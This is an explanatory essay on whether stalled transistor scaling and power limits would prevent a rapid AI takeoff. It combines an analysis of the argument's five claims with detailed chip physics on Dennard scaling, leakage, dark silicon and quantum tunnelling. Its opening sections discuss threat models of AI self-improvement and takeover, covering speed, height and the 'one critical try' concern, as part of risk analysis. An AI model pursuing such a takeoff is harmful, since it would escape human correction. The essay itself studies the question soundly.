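# Whether the end of Moore's law and Dennard scaling makes AI hardware too power-hungry for a dangerous takeoff

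## The argument and the quantities it rests on

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at a given cost, doubles about every two years. For decades, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage in step with its size, which kept power per unit of chip area constant, so a chip with more transistors ran no hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, and Moore's law has slowed since.

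Many fears about AI centre on a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and quickly goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. Some critics of these fears argue that if transistors have nearly stopped improving, such AI would need more electricity and money than the world can supply.

### The five claims

Proponents usually put the objection in a sentence or two, but it takes five claims to get from transistors to safety:

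1. Transistors stop improving.
2. The energy that each computing operation takes therefore stops falling.
3. More computing then needs proportionally more power.
4. The world's supply of power and money has limits.
5. A dangerous takeoff needs more computing than those limits allow.

The argument works only if all five claims are true. If engineers find ways to save energy that do not depend on smaller transistors, energy per operation will keep falling even though transistors have stalled, and the argument will fail at its second step. It will also fail if the limits on power lie a thousandfold above present use and a takeoff needs only a hundredfold increase. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Failure of the argument would remove one reason to think that no takeoff is coming, without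 showing that one is.

The first claim matters because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, have become faster mainly through smaller transistors and larger numbers of processing cores, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*. The claim that energy per operation will stop falling once transistors stop shrinking is a separate one, and the recent record counts against it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *AI energy use* that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years, long after Dennard scaling ended. But demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency, and as of 2025 the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year.

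### Who argues it

The plainest version of the argument is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023), which starts from the premise that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Hartmann expects AI to follow an S-shaped curve, as bacteria do in a dish, and to flatten out within a factor of ten of the present level of human knowledge. He gives five constraints as the reason: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of scientific experiment and the unpredictability of the world.

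Moore's law comes first on Hartmann's list, but he gives thin evidence that it is ending. He cites a 2015 remark by Intel's chief executive that the company's cadence was now closer to two and a half years than two, and Wikipedia's statements that transistor scaling had reached its physical limits and that most forecasters expected the law to end by around 2025. Growth at the slower cadence is still exponential, multiplying the transistor count by 16 in a decade, compared with 32 when it doubles every two years. One commenter objected that executives make such remarks mostly to reassure investors, and listed other routes to better hardware, such as stacking chips in three dimensions and new memory designs. Hartmann replied, in the comments under *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, that he was no more qualified to judge Moore's law than Wikipedia's editors were, and that a shortage of data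 would stop AI even if Moore's law continued indefinitely.

He anticipated the objection that better algorithms could make up for stalled progress in chips. He answered with an analogy to sorting algorithms, where the largest gains came early, between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later methods have been only slightly better. In the comments, he called this his weakest point.

Hartmann also has an argument about the burden of proof. He says exponential growth requires that no constraint bind, so a single constraint is enough to stop it. That is correct, but the constraint must also bind early enough to matter, and he concedes that a limit AI reached only after using up the universe's resources would come too late to help anyone. His argument therefore depends on where the limits lie, and he gives no estimate for chips. His passage on chips also doesn't mention electricity.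 He goes straight from stalled transistors to stalled computing power, leaving out energy per operation and the supply of power.

Other writers supply those steps. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues from the gap in energy efficiency between computers and the human brain. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) contends that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Vinding's *The future of growth* combines the approaching limits of silicon with limits on the growth of energy use. An essay in Nautilus scorns the idea that anyone could build a 100-gigawatt computing cluster within six years.

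The idea predates the current AI boom. AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2017) quoted Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, who thought the laws of physics would prevent dystopian predictions about AI from coming true. A recent press version, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025), contrasts the heat limits that Moore's law ran into with the hope that AI will escape such limits by building itself.

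In a related academic argument, Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, that the case for self-improving AI that quickly far surpasses humans rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper uses Moore's law as an analogy. Packing ever more transistors into the same space has become expensive, physically difficult and energy-intensive, and progress in AI may meet similar barriers. This is a more cautious use of the same facts because it requires only a slowdown.

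Some people accept much of the physics but are not reassured by it. In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a policy paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Maryam Cope writes that power has become the binding constraint on AI. Her "Watt's Law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips and memory to networks and software. She thinks that gains across the system could together outpace Moore's law if enough power is available. Anyone who accepts the five claims has to reject this view.

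### Units and terms

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so FLOP per joule, the measure of energy efficiency used from here on, equals FLOP/s per watt.

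An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Its thermal design power is the sustained power, in watts, that its cooling must remove, so it is a fair guide to the power the chip draws when busy. Dividing the chip's rated FLOP/s by its thermal design power gives its rated FLOP per joule. This figure depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. A chip can do more operations per joule in an 8-bit format (FP8) than in a 16-bit one (FP16), because moving and multiplying fewer bits takes less energy. Comparisons between chips are therefore misleading when the formats differ.

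Much of the dispute is about orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A twofold error in an estimate rarely changes the verdict on any of the five claims, but a hundredfold error often would.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, the same chips deliver ten times the effective compute on the same electricity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude from software, about 2 from chip technology of the present kind, and about 6 in total from chips that approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of computing. These are rough figures that leave out human constraints. They put most of the remaining room in software, and even half the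 software estimate, in orders of magnitude, would match the total from chips. The first four claims concern only physical compute, so they would not apply to a software-driven takeoff, in which better algorithms run on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

### Speed, height and danger

"Takeoff" covers both speed and height, which the objection treats differently. Speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and height is the level at which the improvement ends. The takeoff Thorstad argues against, in which AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, combines the two. So does the "foom" that Cannell (2023) criticises in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a leap from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours.

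A limit on power could restrict how fast a takeoff goes without restricting how far it goes, or the reverse. If new power stations take years to build, a takeoff that depends on them is slow, but it may still reach the same level. A fixed ceiling on the world's computing power, by contrast, would do little to determine how fast AI approaches that ceiling. One commenter on Hartmann's post agreed with him that the curve must flatten, but expected it to flatten far above human level. The two quantities are linked, though, because a fast takeoff can last only if the limits are far enough above its starting point. Forethought therefore treats the height of the limits as affecting the maximum pace.

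AI could be dangerous without a fast takeoff or abilities far above human level. Hartmann sets aside the risks from AI at or slightly above human level, and he names engineered pathogens and media manipulation as dangers outside his argument. Cannell singles out a sudden takeoff because it would leave humanity one critical try, with no chance to learn from failures. A slower takeoff would allow more time for correction, though people could still waste it. So even if all five claims were right, they would rule out only disasters that depend on a large and rapid increase in computing.

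### From power to compute

One identity connects the quantities:

**compute per year = power × FLOP per joule × utilisation × seconds in a year**

Power here means the power that reaches the accelerators. Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they deliver as useful work over the year. It falls below one because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and because machines break down. Watts are joules per second, so the product is in FLOP.

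A site that draws one gigawatt (GW), or 10⁹ watts, delivers about 41 percent of that, or 410 megawatts, to its GPUs. This figure comes from the overheads at peak operation in Epoch AI (2025), *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers*, which are based largely on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The other parts of a server, such as its ordinary processors and internal links, raise the power to 1.53 times that of the GPUs alone. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, for a combined factor of 2.44. Real sites vary, particularly in their cooling. Epoch AI used a similar multiplier of 2.5 to estimate the power behind all AI chips.

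The GPUs in a GB200 system have a thermal design power of about 1,200 watts and a rated speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, which gives 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The site has power for some 340,000 of them. For utilisation, take 40 percent, an assumption in the range that developers have reported for large training runs. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. Then:

4.1 × 10⁸ W × 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

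The result is proportional to each factor. Moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles the chips' rated speed, which roughly doubles the result if the model still works at the lower precision and utilisation stays the same. Utilisation of 20 percent would halve the result.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10²⁶ FLOP. One gigawatt for one year would power about a hundred such runs. In practice the site would produce fewer than a hundred finished models, because developers use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

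Cannell's essay uses a close variant of the identity. He bounds a system's intelligence by the smaller of two products, one for electricity (intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules) and one for money (intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars). Both include intelligence per FLOP, which depends on software, and Cannell places most of the uncertainty there. He thinks a sudden software gain of many orders of magnitude is unlikely.

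His case against a sudden takeoff on the hardware side can be recalculated for the one-gigawatt site. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumed that each further level of capability would need ten times as much compute as the last. If the whole site is used for one training run, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about three and a half days, the next level takes five weeks, and the one after that takes eleven months. Fixed hardware therefore sharply slows this kind of takeoff, as long as the factor of ten holds and better algorithms do not reduce it.

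The stock of hardware has grown, however. In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had under a million high-end GPUs, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The single site in the example is rated at 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly as much as all those GPUs combined.

Growth factors multiply just as the quantities themselves do. If power doubles every year and FLOP per joule rises by 40 percent a year, compute grows 2.8-fold a year. If FLOP per joule stayed constant, which is the second of the five claims, power would have to rise 2.8-fold a year to produce the same growth in compute. After five years, power would be about 170 times its starting level, compared with 32 times if it doubled each year.

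## Why smaller transistors stopped keeping power density constant

While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation of smaller transistors raised FLOP per joule almost automatically. Around 2005, supply voltage nearly stopped falling. Transistors kept shrinking after that, but each shrink saved much less energy.

### What it costs to switch a transistor

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel, and the transistor turns on when that voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, the transistor is off, but a small current still flows.

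The gate and the channel form a capacitor, and the wire to the next transistor adds more capacitance. To change a signal from 0 to 1, the circuit must charge this capacitance, C, to the supply voltage, V. The supply delivers an energy of C V². Half of it turns into heat during charging, and the other half stays in the capacitor until the signal returns to 0, when it turns into heat too. The switching power of a whole chip is therefore

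**P = activity × C × V² × f**

where C is the chip's total capacitance, f is the clock frequency, and activity is the average share of the capacitance that goes through a full cycle of charge and discharge at each tick of the clock.

If a chip with 100 million transistors, each with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farad), runs at 1 volt and 3 gigahertz with an activity of 10 percent, it draws 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 1² × 3 × 10⁹ = 30 watts. Halving the frequency would reduce this to 15 watts. Halving the voltage instead would reduce it to 7.5 watts, because power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

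### Dennard's rule

In 1974 Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and all its voltages, by the same factor k. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) describes the results as "very convenient". They follow in a few steps:

- Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
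- The current through a switched-on transistor is proportional to the gate's capacitance per unit of area, which rises by k, and to the square of the voltage above the threshold, which falls by k². Current therefore falls by k.
- The time to switch is the charge to be moved, C V, divided by the current. The charge falls by k² and the current by k, so switching takes 1/k of the time and the clock frequency can rise by k.
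- Power per transistor is C V² f, which changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².
- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so power per unit of area does not change.

From one process node (a generation of chip manufacturing) to the next, k was usually about 1.4. Twice as many transistors then fit on the same size chip and run 40 percent faster, using the same total power. The energy per switching event, C V², falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7, so a joule powers 2.7 times as many operations.

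### The same shrink at a fixed voltage

If the dimensions shrink by a factor of k but the voltage stays the same, capacitance still falls by k. If the frequency rises by k as before, power per transistor changes by a factor of (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so it does not fall. With twice as many transistors in the same area, power density doubles. If designers hold the frequency constant instead, power per transistor falls by k and power density grows 1.4 times.

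| Change per generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, frequency rises by k | Voltage fixed, frequency held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

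Dennard returned to the problem three decades later. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) projected that at constant voltage, power density would grow fourfold in two generations, which matches the doubling per generation in the table. The projection assumed that frequency would rise only by k, because strong electric fields make electrons less mobile and stray resistance matters more in small devices. In the simplest theory, which ignores these effects, the stronger field drives more current, so frequency rises by k² and power density by k³.

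At a fixed voltage, the energy per switching event still falls by about 30 percent per generation. The end of Dennard scaling therefore makes energy per operation fall much more slowly, but it does not establish the objection's second claim, that energy per operation stops falling. Over five generations, Dennard's rule would cut the energy of a switching event about 156-fold, while shrinking at a fixed voltage would cut it 5.4-fold. Dennard and colleagues note that this smaller saving depends on the wires shrinking along with the transistors.

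### Why the voltage stopped falling

Chips never followed Dennard's rule exactly. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues traced the supply voltage of microprocessors from the 1980s. The voltage stayed at 5 volts while feature sizes shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5, because a switch to CMOS, a lower-power type of circuit, had saved enough power to make lower voltages unnecessary. From the mid-1990s the voltage fell roughly in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre node. Power density still rose about 30-fold, mainly because designers were doubling clock frequencies every generation, while Dennard's rule allows an increase of only 40 percent.

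The voltage then ran into a limit set by heat. Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and even when the transistor is off, a few have enough energy to get over the barrier into the channel. They make up most of the leakage current, the current that flows through a switched-off transistor. The number that get across falls exponentially as the barrier rises:

**leakage ∝ 10^(−V_th / S), where S is at least (k_B T / q) × ln 10**

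V_th is the threshold voltage, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature k_B T/q is about 26 millivolts, so S is at least 60 millivolts. At that minimum, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies leakage by ten. The minimum does not depend on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

One step of Dennard scaling lowers a transistor's threshold from 300 to 214 millivolts, which raises leakage about 27-fold in the ideal case. A second step lowers the threshold to 153 millivolts and brings leakage to nearly 300 times its original level, on a chip with four times as many transistors.

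Real transistors are less sensitive than this, but they also switch off less sharply, so they need a higher threshold to reach the same low leakage. Dennard and colleagues estimated that it takes about 100 millivolts to change leakage tenfold in a hot chip. The limit S is proportional to absolute temperature, so cooling a chip would lower it, to about 15 millivolts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In the same paper, they consider low-temperature operation as a way to continue scaling, but refrigeration also uses energy.

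Engineers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but the chip would run slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 shrinks that margin from 0.7 volts to 0.4. The chip would use less energy, but designers could already trade speed for energy this way without shrinking the transistors.

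Leakage was negligible for most of the industry's history, so designers could lower the threshold voltage with almost no increase in leakage power. Once leakage became a noticeable share of total power, they had to choose a threshold that balanced it against switching power. Horowitz and colleagues report that the best balance puts leakage at about 30 percent of switching power. Designers of fast chips therefore accepted high leakage deliberately, because a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage to keep the same speed, and the chip would have used more power in total.

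Their calculations for a simple 90-nanometre circuit also show why Dennard's method of lowering the supply and threshold voltages together no longer worked. The best threshold rises as the supply falls, from 182 millivolts at a supply of 1 volt to 321 millivolts at a supply of 550 millivolts. A lower supply slows the circuit, so it leaks for longer during each operation, and a higher threshold reduces that leakage. Dennard and colleagues likewise concluded that the industry had reached the turning point at the 90-nanometre node, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. For the next generation, lowering both voltages would have increased total power at a given performance. Electrons had also begun to tunnel through the gate insulator, which made the insulator hard to thin any further.

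The industry foresaw these problems. According to a comment on the forum LessWrong, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the 1974 paper already mentions the leakage limit, and a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi has a subsection on the "nonscalability" of the threshold voltage. But engineers did not know whether they would find a way around the limit. It took about thirty years to take effect, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting when a trend will end from the physics alone.

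### How chip designers responded

The most visible effect was on clock speeds, which have stayed at roughly 4 to 6 gigahertz in desktop processors since 2005. Ten more generations of 40 percent increases would have taken a 4-gigahertz chip past 100 gigahertz.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat from ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. This is true of chips whose clock speeds keep rising, but transistor counts continued to grow for years after Dennard scaling ended because designers found other ways to limit heat to what cooling could remove.

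Chipmakers responded mainly by putting several processor cores on each chip. Intel cancelled its next single-core design in 2004 and began relying mainly on additional cores to improve performance. Two cores at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, and because they are slower, they can run at a lower voltage. In measurements by Dennard and colleagues, energy per operation varied with voltage to the power of 2.5. If running at half speed allows a drop from 1 volt to 0.8, each operation takes 43 percent less energy. This requires a larger area of silicon and some extra energy to distribute the work and collect the results.

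Dennard and colleagues projected that between the 65- and 32-nanometre nodes, a modest cut in voltage would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32 percent faster, with no increase in total power. Throughput would rise to about 5.3 times its previous level. They assumed that manufacturers would solve the variation between transistors. Threshold voltages at the time varied by about 100 millivolts, and designing for the worst case roughly doubled the energy of each operation.

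Specialised circuits could save more energy, but on a narrower range of work. A general-purpose processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction as well as to do the arithmetic, and a circuit built for one task can skip most of the fetching and decoding. In the interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect then at Georgia Tech, said that single-purpose chips were orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors, with GPUs in between.

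### The dark silicon forecast

If power per transistor falls more slowly than area per transistor, a chip with a fixed power budget eventually cannot run all its transistors at once. The part that must stay off is called "dark silicon", and Esmaeilzadeh led the best-known study of it. At a fixed voltage and frequency, the share of transistors that can be on falls by a factor of 1.4 with each generation, so after five generations only about 19 percent could be on at once.

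In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues replaced this crude arithmetic with a detailed model. They took the relation between speed and power from real processors and scaled it down from the 45-nanometre node to 8 nanometres. Then they searched for the best number and type of cores for twelve parallel programs, within a limit of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres for the cores. Under the industry's roadmap for transistors, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than 50 percent at 8. Projections from different groups that year put the share at 8 nanometres as high as 50 to 80 percent, depending on the processor's design, cooling and workload.

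Performance was the larger worry. Doubling it every generation would have meant a 32-fold gain by 2024, but the model projected an average gain of 7.9-fold at best. With more conservative assumptions about transistors, the gain was only 3.7-fold. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the paper's abstract is the difference between 32 and 7.9; their ratio is about four.

Limited parallelism in software also left parts of the chip dark, because the model stopped adding cores when doubling their number improved performance by less than 10 percent, and it counted the remaining area as dark. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of a program can run in parallel, N cores speed it up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N). A program that is 95 percent parallel runs about 15 times as fast on 64 cores, and can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many cores it uses. Lack of parallelism limited eight of the twelve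 programs more than lack of power did, since they still gained no more than tenfold when Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts.

The forecast has a mixed record. It was right that extra cores would not restore the old pace for ordinary software, and its conservative scenario came much closer to actual clock speeds than the industry roadmap did. The roadmap implied that a 3.06-gigahertz processor would run at nearly 12 gigahertz by the 8-nanometre node, while the conservative scenario implied about 4.1. The paper was less accurate in suggesting that within three to five years, new transistors might bring too little benefit to pay for their development, and that Moore's law might then end. Manufacturers have since gone well past 8 nanometres, to nodes that they sell as 3 nanometres.

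Half-dark chips also did not become the norm in the form the model described, partly because power budgets rose instead of staying fixed as it assumed. The paper noted that GPU power had already been rising gradually. A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system, at about 1,200 watts, has nearly ten times the model's budget, although it spreads that power over much more silicon. Dark silicon is common in a looser sense. A phone's processor has separate circuits for video, photographs and radio signals, and most of them are idle at any moment. Designers accept this because each circuit uses far less energy for its task than a general-purpose core would.

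Researchers also disagreed at the time about whether part of a chip had to stay dark, meaning switched off. Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) titled their paper *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, and for highly parallel work, simple arithmetic supports them. After one shrink at a fixed voltage, a chip has twice the transistors. For the same power as before, it can run either about 71 percent of them at the old speed or all of them at about 71 percent of the old speed. Both choices give about 1.4 times the previous throughput, but the slower clock also leaves room to lower the voltage, so slowing the whole chip is better than switching part of it off.

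### Why AI arithmetic suffered less

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which is very well suited to being split across many slower arithmetic units. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million numbers, each the sum of a thousand products, and each can be computed independently of the others. The fraction of the work that can run in parallel, p in Amdahl's formula, is therefore very close to 1. Speed depends on the total number of operations per second, and twice as many arithmetic units at half the clock speed deliver the same total. A word processor or a web browser spends much of its time on steps that depend on the one before, so a slower clock makes the user wait longer.

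The 2011 study gives some evidence of this. On its twelve general programs, GPU-like chips did worse than conventional ones, with an average gain of only 2.7-fold by the 8-nanometre node under the industry roadmap. But when Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran their model on ray tracing, a highly parallel graphics task, the best design at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and left only 8 percent of the chip dark. They did not test neural networks, but the matrix multiplication those networks rely on is closer to ray tracing than to most of the twelve programs.

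AI also tolerates small errors. Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that he saw a lot of potential in specialisation and in approximate computing, which gives up some accuracy to save energy. AI accelerators use both, with dense circuits for matrix arithmetic and number formats of 16 bits or fewer. Ordinary software can rarely use approximate computing because many of its results, such as bank balances, have to be exact.

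These advantages have limits. Arithmetic units sit idle if memory cannot supply them with numbers fast enough. A language model also generates its answer one piece at a time, each depending on those before it, so operators need to serve many users at once to keep a chip busy.

The threshold voltage also limits AI chips. Shrinking their transistors by one generation at a fixed voltage makes them about 1.4 times as efficient, whereas Dennard scaling would have made them 2.7 times as efficient. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of AI hardware doubles about every two years. If a generation also takes about two years, smaller transistors account for a factor of 1.4 in each doubling, and another factor of 1.4 has to come from elsewhere, such as shorter number formats and more specialised circuits.

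## Quantum tunnelling and how much further transistors can shrink

The leakage that stopped supply voltages from falling comes from electrons with enough thermal energy to get over a barrier. Electrons can also pass through a barrier they don't have the energy to get over, which is called quantum tunnelling. Tunnelling led chipmakers to change the material of the gate insulator in 2007, and it would make silicon transistors leak badly if their gates were only about 5 nanometres long. Gates at the "3 nm" node are still about three times that length. Other problems, mainly in the contacts and wires, are slowing shrinkage before tunnelling does.

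### The tunnelling formula

Quantum mechanics describes an electron as a wave. When the wave meets a barrier, it fades exponentially inside instead of stopping at the surface. If the barrier is thin, a little of the wave remains on the far side, so the electron has a small chance of turning up there. For a barrier of constant height, that chance is approximately

**T ≈ exp(−2d√(2mφ) / ħ)**

where d is the thickness of the barrier, φ is its height above the electron's energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The electron's effective mass, m, is lower in the materials discussed here than in empty space.

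Silicon dioxide, the traditional gate insulator, has a barrier of about 3.1 electronvolts for electrons in silicon, and their effective mass in it is about 0.42 of the free mass. These values give an exponent of −11.7 per nanometre of thickness, so thinning the layer by 0.2 nanometres, roughly one layer of atoms, multiplies the tunnelling current by exp(0.2 × 11.7), or about 10. With the free mass, the factor would be 37. Applying one volt across the insulator tilts the barrier and lowers its average height, which reduces the factor of 10 to between 8 and 9.

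### Through the gate insulator

Designers kept thinning the insulator because a thinner one gives the gate more control over the channel. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, recounts that in 1971 Carver Mead of Caltech calculated that so much current would tunnel through an insulator 5 nanometres thick that many practical uses would suffer. Lower voltages let the industry go well below that limit. Intel's 90-nanometre chips had an insulator 1.2 nanometres thick, about five atoms. By the formula, going from 2 nanometres to 1.2 raises the tunnelling current about ten-thousandfold. If the trend had continued, the insulator would have reached zero thickness by 2005.

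The gate's control depends on its capacitance per unit of area, which is proportional to k/d, where k measures how strongly the insulator responds to an electric field and d is its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9 and hafnium oxide has a k of about 20, so 3 nanometres of hafnium oxide give the same capacitance as 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Hafnium oxide is a weaker barrier, about 1.5 electronvolts high with an effective mass of about 0.2, so each tenfold cut in current requires an extra 0.4 nanometres. But because the layer is five times as thick, the formula still gives a current more than ten thousand times smaller than with silicon dioxide. Real gates gain less, because manufacturers keep a thin film of silicon oxide under the hafnium oxide.

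These "high-k" insulators went into production in 2007. Gordon Moore had been asking since 1991 what the industry would do about Mead's limit, and by Gargini's account nobody acted until companies from five regions drew up a joint roadmap in 1998 and governments began funding nanotechnology research. Mead was right that a thin layer of silicon dioxide leaks too much, but manufacturers got past the limit by using a different material.

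### From source to drain

Tunnelling from source to drain is harder to avoid, because the barrier is the switched-off channel itself, which is about as thick as the gate is long. The barrier is also only a few tenths of an electronvolt high, much lower than an insulator's. With a height of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.2 electron masses, the exponent in the tunnelling probability is −2.5 per nanometre of channel. About one electron in ten trillion gets through a 12-nanometre channel, compared with about four in a million at 5 nanometres and five in ten thousand at 3.

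At room temperature, about one electron in 100,000 has enough thermal energy to get over the same barrier. Tunnelling therefore exceeds thermal leakage when the gate is shorter than about 4.6 nanometres. Real barriers are rounded, so they are thinner at the top than at the base, and tunnelling begins to matter at slightly longer gate lengths.

Sarah Constantin's essay in Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that also puts the minimum at 4 to 5 nanometres, but for a different reason. At that size, the energy needed to switch a transistor is close to that of random thermal fluctuations, so the transistor would turn on and off by chance. Both limits depend on the material. Electrons in molybdenum disulphide have an effective mass of about 0.5 times the free electron mass, which moves the tunnelling crossover to about 2.9 nanometres. Constantin mentions a Tsinghua University team that claims to have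 made a 0.34-nanometre transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulphide, but notes that making one transistor in a laboratory is far from putting hundreds of billions on a chip.

Silicon transistors still work close to the size limit. Semiconductor Digest describes transistors that Intel researchers built with 6-nanometre gates. The gates controlled the current better as the researchers thinned the silicon channel from 10 nanometres, but the improvement levelled off below 4 nanometres. Lammers reports that below 3 nanometres, electrons scattered off the channel's surfaces and flowed less easily.

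### Real dimensions at "3 nm"

The most useful measure of a transistor's size is the gate pitch, the distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next. It is 45 nanometres for TSMC's N3 process and 50 for Intel's newer 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* breaks the pitch down into the gate length, the width of one metal contact, and the thickness of the two insulating spacers that separate the gate from the contacts.

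The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast by engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers and universities. Its *More Moore* (2020) projects that gate length will level off at about 12 nanometres and gate pitch at 38. That pitch includes the gate, a contact of about 14 nanometres and two spacers of about 6 nanometres each. According to Communications of the ACM, a 12-nanometre gate is only 25 percent shorter than what is possible at the 3 nm node, which implies a gate length of about 16 nanometres at that node.

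At a gate length of 12 nanometres, tunnelling from source to drain is still negligible. The gate length stops shrinking there because the drain's electric field starts to override the gate's. The pitch stops shrinking because the other parts cannot get smaller without making the transistor worse. A narrower contact has more resistance, and IRDS estimated in 2020 that resistance outside the channel already reduced a transistor's current by 40 percent or more. A thinner spacer adds capacitance, which increases switching energy.

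### Successive transistor designs

Until 2011 transistors were flat, with the gate lying on top of the channel. A common approximation for how far the drain's field reaches into the channel is

**λ ≈ √(3 × t × d / n)**

where t is the thickness of the silicon channel, d is the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the gate the same capacitance, n is the number of sides the gate covers, and 3 is the ratio of silicon's k to silicon dioxide's. As a rule of thumb, the transistor turns off cleanly if the gate is at least six times as long as λ. With a 5-nanometre channel and d of 0.8 nanometres, the minimum gate length is about 21 nanometres for a gate on one side, 12 for three sides and 10 for four.

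The FinFET, which Intel put into production in 2011, raises the channel into a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. Designers then made the fins taller and used fewer of them per transistor, which saved area. But fins cannot get much thinner, so gate lengths stopped shrinking.

Gate-all-around transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets and wrap the gate around each one. In 2020, IRDS forecast that this change would start after 2022 and that FinFETs would last until about 2025. The forecast was close. *State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025) reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began mass production of its first gate-all-around process, N2, in late 2025.

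Backside power delivery reduces problems with a chip's wiring by moving the wires that supply power beneath the transistors. In most chips, these wires share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. Each copper wire needs a lining that stops the copper from spreading into its surroundings. The lining does not get thinner in proportion to the wire, so a narrow wire contains little copper, and electrons also scatter off its sides. Both effects raise the wire's resistance, and in 2020 IRDS described wire resistance as increasing exponentially. Power wires beneath the transistors can be thicker, so they lose less voltage, and the signal wires above have more room. Intel uses this method in 18A. A16 will be TSMC's first node with it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026), and TSMC (2026) has also announced A12, a version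 of its later A14 process with backside power.

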